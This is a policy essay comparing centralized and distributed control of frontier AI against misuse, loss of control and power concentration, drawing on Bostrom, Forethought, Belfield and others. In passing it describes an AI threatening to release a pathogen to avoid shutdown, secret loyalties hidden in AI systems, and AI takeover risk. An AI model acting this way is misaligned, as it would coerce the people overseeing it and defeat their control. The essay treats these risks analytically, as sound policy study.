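# Centralizing or distributing advanced AI: why neither option is safest against every threat

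## What the choice is and what would make one option robust

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A handful of companies train these models today, and there is a long-running policy dispute over how many others should be able to build, keep copies of or use them. Centralization reduces the number of actors who build, hold or control access to frontier AI, while distribution increases the number who can build, hold or freely use advanced AI.

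In practice, governments, companies and regulators each make part of this choice. A government can merge its country's leading laboratories into one national project or leave them to compete. A company with a strong new model can keep the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, a practice known as open weights. A regulator can restrict the strongest models to vetted users or leave them on general sale.

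Some of these options have already been proposed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get most of the advanced chips first. The partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects worldwide from perhaps four to perhaps one, which the paper describes as a further concentration of power.

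### Four things that can be centralized

Two people can agree on every fact about the AI industry and still disagree about whether it is centralized, because the word covers at least four separate matters:

- Training: how many organizations can build a frontier model.
- Holding: how many have a copy of the weights.
- Use: how many people can set the model to tasks of their own choosing.
- Rules: how many bodies decide what holders and users may do, and can make it stick.

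Much of this division comes from an online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, which separates the development of AI, the provision of AI services and control over what the systems actually do. A commenter objected that these are linked, because whoever trains or hosts the models can cut everybody else off, and would probably do so just when it mattered. The essay's author replied that Amazon could in principle lock customers out of the servers they rent, but it depends on their fees and has contracts with them. The author also granted that the government might have had the real control all along, since a legislature can nationalize an industry, which is a good reason to put rules on a separate scale. The commenter has a point too, because wide use of a model that only a few companies hold lasts only as long as those companies, and the state above them, allow it.

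A single national project concentrates the training and holding of models by design, but it need not concentrate their use. It might reserve its models for defense and intelligence agencies, or it might let others use them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a version that does only the initial training and safety testing. That project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. One government would set the rules, subject to whatever scrutiny its courts and legislature could maintain.

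When a few closed companies develop advanced AI, training and holding the models are more loosely concentrated, and use is spread across a very large number of paying and non-paying customers. The companies write the terms of use, subject to the laws governments pass.

Releasing a model's weights openly distributes possession of the model about as widely as possible, and use of it almost as widely, since people need only the hardware to run it. It also distributes most of the power to set rules, because a developer can attach a license to the files but cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's machine. But it barely distributes the ability to train models. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds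 of the world's AI computing capacity. People who download an open model can change it as they please, but very few of them could have made it, and they depend on somebody continuing to publish new ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, had already argued that openness has many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, the remaining differences between them are in computing power and data.

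### The threats

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a catastrophe, and how. Most of the arguments in this dispute rely on three threat models.

Misuse is people using AI to cause mass harm, for example by cyberattack or biological attack. The harm may come from the system doing exactly what its user wants. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, plan to use security, monitoring and access restrictions to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. These measures are already a step toward fewer holders and fewer users.

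Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. Racing, in which developers or states cut safety work in order to stay ahead of rivals, makes it more likely. Bostrom gives the mechanism. Suppose that an AI system otherwise works, but that making it controllable would take another six months. A developer with a year's lead can afford the six months. A developer with a month's lead cannot, unless it is willing to hand first place to somebody less careful, and the more close competitors there are, the better the odds that at least one of them will skip the work. The same goes for a safety mechanism that makes the system a hundred times slower. Racing therefore counts here as a cause of loss of control. As a fourth threat it would count the same catastrophe twice. (It does feed the other threats somewhat. Forethought points out that a project in a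 hurry also has less time to protect its weights or to guard against a coup.)

Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control over others. Stead and Hobbs break the extreme form into steps: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. They see the entrenchment as the main novelty. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom could refuse. A ruler with enough loyal AI systems might need far fewer of them.

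Definitions of this last threat vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, uses a category that includes unequal distribution of AI's benefits and the resulting inequality. That inequality could be serious, but voters can still respond to it, for example by taxing rich companies. The threat that matters for this choice is one that voters could no longer do anything about.

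*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that misaligned systems, harmful human use, failing organizations and competitive pressure need not have the same causes or respond to the same safeguards. For example, a measure that keeps outsiders away from a model does not prevent misuse by insiders who are authorized to use it.

### What a robust option looks like

Here, an option is robust if it is at least as good as its alternatives against every threat considered, and better against at least one. Decision theorists call this weak dominance. If $R_i(a)$ is the expected harm from threat $i$ under option $a$, then $a$ is robust compared with $b$ when $R_i(a) \le R_i(b)$ for every threat $i$, with a strict inequality for at least one. People choosing between $a$ and $b$ then don't have to agree on which threat is the most likely or the worst, because $a$ does at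 least as well as $b$ however they weight the threats.

Biosecurity has a fairly clear example. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, speaking to 80,000 Hours as head of the biosecurity programme at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued for stockpiling elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks. Each filters out about 99% of incoming particles, works for six months on the same filters and lasts 20 years in storage. A mask without an exhaust valve also filters the breath the wearer exhales. If two people both wear one, the amount of virus that passes between them falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), which Snyder-Beattie says would stop even measles.

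An outbreak could arise naturally, and Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate of roughly even odds that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID arrives within 25 years. Terrorists could also start one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. States have done far more, and the Soviet programme of the 1970s and 1980s employed tens of thousands of scientists. The most speculative source is an AI system, which cannot be infected and might threaten to release a pathogen to keep people from shutting it down. Masks reduce the threat in all these cases, because any respiratory pathogen has to get into somebody's lungs, whatever its source.

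Detection passes the same test. Existing methods screen for known pathogens, so a new one can spread undetected. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the United States to adopt metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample and so detects both known and unknown pathogens. This early warning is useful even before anyone knows who is to blame.

A stockpile of masks, however, is robust only if the potential victims have one too. Governments are deterred from releasing a contagious weapon partly because the disease may spread back across their own borders. A government with masks for its own people, facing rivals with none, would have less to fear.

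### The same test applied to AI

The table below compares centralization with distribution, taking each as a general direction of policy. "Better" means less risk than under the other option.

| Threat | Centralization | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: biological attack | Better | Worse |
| Misuse: cyberattack | Disputed | Disputed |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Disputed |
| Power concentration | Worse | Better |

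The case for the biological row depends on how many actors could release a destructive organism. Bostrom imagines a world where engineering one has become cheap while protection against it remains very expensive. If many independent actors have the means, sooner or later one of them will release it, by accident, as blackmail or in war, and each additional actor makes that more likely. Masks and detection would narrow the gap between the cost of attack and the cost of defense, but an extra attacker still wouldn't make anyone safer. The case is strongest when comparing closed models with open weights. It is weaker when comparing one closed project with several because, as Forethought notes, a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal but also much more tempting. Forethought still leans toward the view that fewer thieves would succeed with a single project.

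Cyberattack has its own row because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws first, and people who have thought hard about it disagree over which side gains more.

Centralizing AI development could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. A single national project would have no domestic rivals to race against, but Forethought expects that a rival state might speed up in response, and is unsure whether racing between the United States and China would increase or decrease overall. A single project would also lose the incentives that competitors have to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety work. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which is about balancing institutional power over AI, argues more generally that central functions can prevent catastrophes, but that too much centralization creates single points of failure. But having many AI systems does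 not guarantee that they will keep one another in check. Bostrom observes that copies of one design may all have the same flaw, and that the existence of many competing humans did little to help other hominid species.

Centralizing AI development would generally raise the risk of power concentration, though it is less clear by how much. Forethought lists what is lost when several projects become one: competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, commercial pressure to sell good AI to everyone else, and some distance between the developer and the government. It would probably also be easier to install a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group, because fewer outsiders would be equipped to find it. Bostrom describes an exception, which applies only if computing power is no longer the bottleneck. If all the code is public and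 only one clever idea is missing, a small group could add the idea and take control, and openness would have helped it.

Neither option is robust, because centralization is worse on power concentration and distribution is worse on biological attack. These two rows are enough to show this, whichever way the disputed rows come out. Adding more threats would not change the result, because each option would still be worse on one of these two.

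This result doesn't make the two options equally good, and a third arrangement might still beat both. Forethought's project is one attempt, since it mostly centralizes the training and holding of models but leaves their use mostly distributed. But the conflict is sharpest over use, where it is hard to avoid by design. Suppose that a government restricts the strongest model to vetted users. This keeps the model from a would-be poisoner, but also from a newspaper that is trying to work out what the government is doing with its own copy. Giving the newspaper access would require some way to keep excluding the poisoner.

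### Barak's axis of control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reached a similar view in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He supposes that the transition to AGI has gone very badly and asks what could have led there. He considers several scenarios partly because measures against one "might end up amplifying another", and he finds this conflict especially marked between control and distribution. Control measures include restrictions on frontier models, on information about AI research and on open-source releases, while distribution measures include broad access and more transparency about how governments and AI laboratories use AI internally.

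Barak also describes a scenario in which a measure against misuse does harm. Terrorists use AI in an attack that falls short of catastrophe. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release, so the best systems are used only inside the laboratories and for national security. Rumors spread about what they can do. China gives up on open models and begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes that it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Every step is a guess, but such a measure could plausibly lead to a worse race and a more dangerous concentration of power.

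He doesn't think either extreme would end well, but he leans toward distribution, with restrictions tailored narrowly to specific, measurable risks. He also thinks some measures would be good in most of his scenarios: better technical safety, stronger defenses against cyber and biological attack, laws that limit AI surveillance, and capable AI in the hands of oversight bodies. Forethought has a similar but shorter list, which includes methods for preventing secret loyalties and research into better information security. So AI policy does have some robust, or nearly robust, measures. But they don't settle how many developers there should be, because they tend to be worth having whatever the number.

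### Two ways the claim could be wrong

One option might still improve every row, and some advocates of openness come close to saying that openness does. In a statement reproduced by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming" and included safety among them. In a 2015 remark that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk said the best defense against misuse of AI is for as many people as possible to have it, because no small group could then have an "AI superpower". That is a good argument about power concentration, but it doesn't show why a lone attacker with a pathogen would be less dangerous if everyone had the same tools. To establish that distribution is robust, its supporters would have to show that wide access helps defenders more than attackers in biology as well as in software, and that distribution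 is also safer against loss of control.

Supporters of centralization, for their part, would have to design a project that leaves everyone else no more vulnerable to it than they are to several competing companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes congressional and judicial oversight for its allied partnership. Forethought considers similar checks but worries that a project with enough power could ignore them.

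The other possibility is that one row matters so much that the rest hardly count. LeCun's statement also relies on this idea, since he rates the near-term dangers of proprietary AI well above any catastrophe from misuse of open models. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do net harm, but it says it could be wrong if the risk of AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, outweighs the risk from concentrated power. Forethought doubts this but says it has not modeled it. It also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many colleagues' estimates. A reader who put it at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still favor centralization.

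Ranking the threats by severity is hard. Sienicki and Sienicki class permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome alongside extinction, even if people survive and live comfortably, so extinction does not obviously outweigh every other threat. Even if one threat did outweigh the rest, it would settle the choice only if we knew whether centralizing raises or lowers that risk. Someone convinced that loss of control matters most still has to work out whether having fewer developers would make it less likely, which is one of the cells marked disputed.

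## The case for keeping frontier AI in few hands

The case for centralization starts with counting. Suppose that $n$ actors each have an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, that each has the same probability $p$ of causing one over some period, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the combined probability is about 0.5% with five actors and about 63% with a thousand, even if the actors in the larger group are no more reckless than those in the smaller one.

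The formula assumes that the actors' risks are independent, which is doubtful, because they share a world. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weapon everyone fears can't be built at all, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each actor has a 1% chance of using it. Any single actor still has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the totals change:

| Number of actors | Independent risks of 0.1% each | Same average risk, shared uncertainty |
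|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

Adding actors increases the risk in both columns, although the 63% is not a forecast. Extra actors could make the world safer only by lowering one another's chances of causing harm, for example by using their AI to defend against attackers. They might also raise those chances by racing one another.

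The other assumption, that $p$ is the same for everyone, is false. If 999 actors are harmless and one has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 50%, and removing half of the actors at random has only an even chance of removing the dangerous one. So who holds the AI can matter more than how many do. Supporters of centralization can accept this, since a government can vet and watch five companies but not everybody who downloads a file. But it also weakens their case, because a lone project might be very unlikely to release a pathogen and much more likely to seize power. A project with a 10% chance of seizing power would be as likely to cause a catastrophe as about 105 independent actors at 0.1% each.

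### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some gray (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

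The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

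Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, hundreds of people would probably have destroyed a city each, without any need to coordinate. A more destructive attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilization might well cope. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably wouldn't last more than a few years. Much of the case for keeping frontier AI in few hands therefore rests on the risk of biological attacks.

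In some of the other vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, the danger comes from a few powerful actors. For example, a technology might make a nuclear first strike safe for whoever launches it, tempting each of two ordinary, self-interested governments to go first. Reducing the number of actors from thousands to two would not remove that temptation. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) in the same class.

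Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world and finds two of them weak. Stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing particular dangerous lines of work could help. Changing people's motives would achieve little unless it reached nearly everyone. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take. The same reasoning suggests that halving the number of people with access to a dangerous model would do little. Going from a thousand people to five takes between seven and eight halvings, so the argument supports drastic centralization much more than modest restrictions.

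The remaining two are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", though he thinks requiring the consent of several independent parties might reduce the risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on whether the remedies are worth it.

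He also suggests milder measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being allowed to buy a synthesis machine. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers, without publishing the weights, is doing much the same thing. So the best reply supporters of centralization have to people who fear for liberty is that supervising a handful of suppliers now may avoid having to watch everyone later.

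### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which everyone wants the common good and any one member can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is optimal, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder valued the item more highly than everyone else did and so may well have paid too much.

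Suppose publishing a model's weights would do net harm, but each developer who has such a model has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. A single release is enough to cause the harm. If the developers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 16% with one developer, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A few developers could follow it more easily than many, since they could meet and agree. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit the historical record does not clearly support the principle. The principle may also trouble anyone worried about concentrated power. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about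 the hydrogen bomb, and the writer, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy was helping the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. That decision may have been reckless. But an employee who exposed a plot inside a secret AI project might also be acting against the judgment of every colleague, and a strong norm of conformity would discourage both.

### Weapons without a defense

The argument about cheap weapons appears in a particularly direct form in an online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, whose author works on limiting the spread of offensive AI capabilities. A weapon is offense-dominant, in the essay's sense, if defending against it is impossible or absurdly inefficient. The argument runs as follows:

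1. Advanced AI will make it possible to build some cheap, extremely destructive weapons that are offense-dominant.
2. Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training an AI system with a given level of ability, so without controls more and more people will be able to build such weapons.
3. Mutual deterrence might restrain two or three holders, but it breaks down as the number grows.
4. The only realistic protection is therefore to stop the capability from spreading, and that requires an authority with a strategic advantage over everybody else.

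Supporters of concentration object to relying on defense instead because an attacker needs only one gap, so defense would have to work everywhere. An attacker can concentrate on whatever the defenders have neglected, or release two pandemics at once against a country that has prepared for one. Someone who can't get a missile past an interceptor can put the bomb in a shipping container. Even if screening and monitoring largely solved the problem of ordinary pathogens, they might fail against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

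The author expects the United States and China to nationalize the first laboratories to reach superintelligence and then cooperate to keep it from others, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Ordinary people could still use AI for most purposes. For example, a superhuman AI medical researcher could look for new drugs for anyone who asked, once the central authority had made sure it would refuse to design a pathogen. On this view, waiting makes the problem worse, because as costs fall each year, more people have to be policed, and by more intrusive means.

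The argument is valid, or close to it, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. A commenter on the essay rejects that premise, arguing that bioweapons are slow, drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, and no terrorist cell will defeat an army. But a group doesn't have to defeat an army to kill a large part of the population. Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology and computer security is partly an empirical question, but both sides are guessing about weapons that nobody has invented yet.

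### Would people live well under a few rulers?

A monopoly on such weapons would leave the rest of humanity at the mercy of whoever held it. The essay accepts this but argues that most people might still be all right. If AI makes goods and labor abundant enough, giving everyone an excellent life would cost a tiny fraction of what the rulers own, and most people care at least a little about others. A few generous rulers would be enough. The less generous ones couldn't push them aside, because the generous rulers would have terrible weapons too, just as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter a far stronger United States. The essay doesn't treat inequality as a problem in itself, provided that the people at the bottom are comfortable.

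The commenter replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, often a stronger one. In the past the powerful exploited the masses when they could get away with it, and being economically useful didn't protect people, since a slave can mine diamonds. The commenter credits firearms with changing this, because they let a peasant shoot a knight. Inequality of money tends to turn into inequality of power, so the commenter expects comfort without power to be short-lived. North Korea is a good example, because its weapons protect the regime and do nothing for its citizens.

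The commenter concludes that cheap offense-dominant weapons are good, which is the weakest part of the reply. A peasant with a musket could threaten a knight without endangering the next village, but a contagious pathogen could spread there. The point about comfort doesn't depend on that conclusion. People who rely on one ruler's generosity, and on that ruler's readiness to threaten the others, have no remedy if the ruler dies or changes their mind.

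*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another online essay, goes much further, arguing that the fewer people who initially control artificial superintelligence (ASI), the safer everyone will be. In the author's view, past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or had advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems and would probably become a better person over decades of security and honest advice. The author puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% and that of very bad ones at 1–10%.

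The essay is more persuasive when it argues against distributing AI. If many people have AI that can invent weapons and improve itself, preventing disaster seems to require surveillance of every workshop and computer, and whoever runs that surveillance has the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid. The author says encryption might one day let many parties share the job, but hasn't seen a convincing proposal.

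The psychological argument is much weaker. A critic in the comments argues that nobles who made serfs suffer for a modest profit were showing their character, and that removing the profit motive doesn't make such people kind. The author answers that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this would be enough once generosity requires no sacrifice. No ruler has ever held secure, unlimited power, so the theory can't be tested against history. By the author's own figures, a single ruler's 1–10% risk equals that of roughly 10 to 105 independent actors at 0.1% each, so one ruler would be safer than a thousand holders but not clearly safer than a handful. The author also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than an individual, would prefer to slow AI development if that were possible, and believes that spreading today's open models probably makes the world safer.

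### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Actual policy proposals are more moderate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for several responsible states to have advanced AI and for denying dangerous capabilities to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Its general rule is to spread a technology widely if it favors defenders and to restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. It puts AI that could help with bioweapons or attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted class.

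Controls would start with the chips. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a license that identifies the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. New firmware could let a chip estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from known landmarks. The chip could then shut itself down if it was in the wrong country. Chips might also need regular cryptographic permission to keep running.

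To protect model weights, companies would vet staff more thoroughly, restrict access to the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not the best state spies. Security strong enough to stop those spies could take years to achieve and would drive away Chinese nationals, who they say make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

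Finally, developers would control what people can do with the models they sell. The models would refuse dangerous requests, filters would catch some of what got through, and identity checks would let verified virologists do work that anonymous users could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their system to build a weapon of mass destruction. These measures don't have to be perfect, because under this proposal nonproliferation is meant to allow time for stockpiling protective equipment and strengthening infrastructure.

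*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for keeping frontier AI in few hands but firmly rejects a monopoly. A US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for it to succeed. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage any such bid, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centers. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It also concedes that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might build an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

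Within each country, they worry that a government could later take back any wealth it had shared out. They therefore suggest giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers today can withhold their labor. The idea is ingenious, but it conflicts with the rest of the plan. A government that can remotely disable a smuggler's chips could probably disable its opponents' chips too, and a citizen's key would work only as long as the government was willing to honor it. The chip controls may also weaken over time if the cost of training a dangerous system keeps falling.

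### A US-led allied partnership

The allied partnership that Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would centralize much more. The United States would train frontier models jointly with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and with the leading AI and chip companies. Belfield's closest analogy is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies who shared the cost, though he notes that it became notorious for overruns. China would not be a member because the risk of espionage would be too high.

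The project would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on terms and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and testing throughout.
3. If that goes well, they repeat it at a larger scale with each new generation of chips.
4. They fold in the remaining private and national projects. Nobody bans these, but the best chips go to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.
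5. They negotiate monitoring and verification agreements with rival states.

Users would use the finished models through the partnership's own servers or through licensed companies and public bodies that received the weights under supervision. Belfield likens this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations.

He ranks the partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse by its own operators. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his judgments, and he says he is contributing to the debate, not settling it. He expects less misuse because a project with many partners has to share information and discuss its evidence, and a leader would find it hard to secretly persuade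 all of them to join a surprise attack, whereas the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president.

This is a decent argument for preferring an allied project to a national one. It is a less convincing argument for preferring an allied project to several competing companies, and Belfield concedes that merging those companies into the project would concentrate power further. He responds that the cost of training was already concentrating power, since by his 2024 estimates a frontier cluster could soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But even if only four companies could afford to compete, three of them could still expose misconduct by the fourth.

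Much therefore depends on the checks on the project. Besides oversight by Congress and the courts, Belfield asks for strong protection for whistleblowers and an internal culture of open debate. He wants open debate because secrecy helped produce the false alarms of the Cold War, including the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", by leaving too few people in a position to question them. The allies are a further, limited check. Belfield expects the US government to consult them but make the final decisions, and they would have the right to complain or to leave. The threat to leave gives them leverage while the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. They would have less leverage once the computing clusters, which Belfield would put on American soil, were full of the allies' chips and the project had no competitors left for them to join.

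## The case for spreading advanced AI widely

An ally with no other AI project to join has to accept whatever terms it is offered. Many supporters of distribution fear that everyone who depends on AI will end up in the same position. They give three separate arguments for spreading AI, some of which support spreading it more widely than others.

### Access as political power

The political argument is that whoever controls access to something people need for their work ends up governing them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compared AI to railroads, oil, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained power from it. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but objects that a few private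 companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on frontier AI and what they may research.

Konwinski's example is a policy at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system on them. Researchers objected that Anthropic was changing the model's behavior without telling anyone, and the company backed down. Konwinski doesn't think this settles the matter, because Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many of the people who run these companies thoughtful and serious.

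Anthropic's retreat suggests that critics had some influence over it, presumably because customers can switch to a competitor. But that pressure works only if competitors exist and people find out what the company has done.

Konwinski would like AI to develop more like the internet did. Telephone and computing companies had strong reasons to want a closed network, but Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let any network communicate with any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. The comparison has a weakness, which Konwinski partly recognizes. A protocol costs almost nothing to copy, but training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, which a university can't afford even if nobody forbids it to train one.

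He therefore proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give researchers from many institutions large-scale computing power, access to the best models and operational support. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that having less money will push its researchers toward designs and safety techniques that the laboratories overlook.

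This would add at least one serious organization to those that can study and build advanced models, and its researchers wouldn't depend for their jobs on a company selling products. The commons would still have gatekeepers, because somebody has to decide who gets computing time. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", but he gives no rule for what the commons should do with a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

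It is also unclear how much power people gain from access to a technology. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, gives the example of an open-source web browser. Anyone may modify it, but only a tiny fraction of people know how, and fewer have the time. Someone with a very capable AI could ask it to rewrite the browser for them. Nielsen expects this to restore only part of the lost control, because specifying exactly what you want is a rare skill too. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, worries that open models would mainly embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers benefits from escaping a supplier's terms of use, but it still has no say over what the next model will be like or whether anyone will publish it.

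### Single points of failure and outside eyes

The safety argument appears in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published it on July 24, while the Trump administration was debating what to do about popular Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a potential ban.

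The signatories argue that a model isn't safe just because it is closed. Attackers can breach it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. When everyone relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software, and they give defenders AI comparable to what attackers use.

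Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a business pick a cheaper model for an easy task, keep its data to itself and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

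Many of the first signatories stood to gain from what they recommended. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when people run more models. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Less than three weeks later, Meta announced a new focus on open-weight models, Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, as the three biggest absentees.

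OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, though both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organizing the letter and reports that 235 companies had signed by August 2. The copy on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 signatories a day later, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive has argued that being unable to recall or update released weights becomes more dangerous as models improve.

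Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept this debate shallow. People can profit from an argument and still be right. But many of the 270 companies that signed are in overlapping lines of business, so their judgments are not fully independent, and the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether open models are safe.

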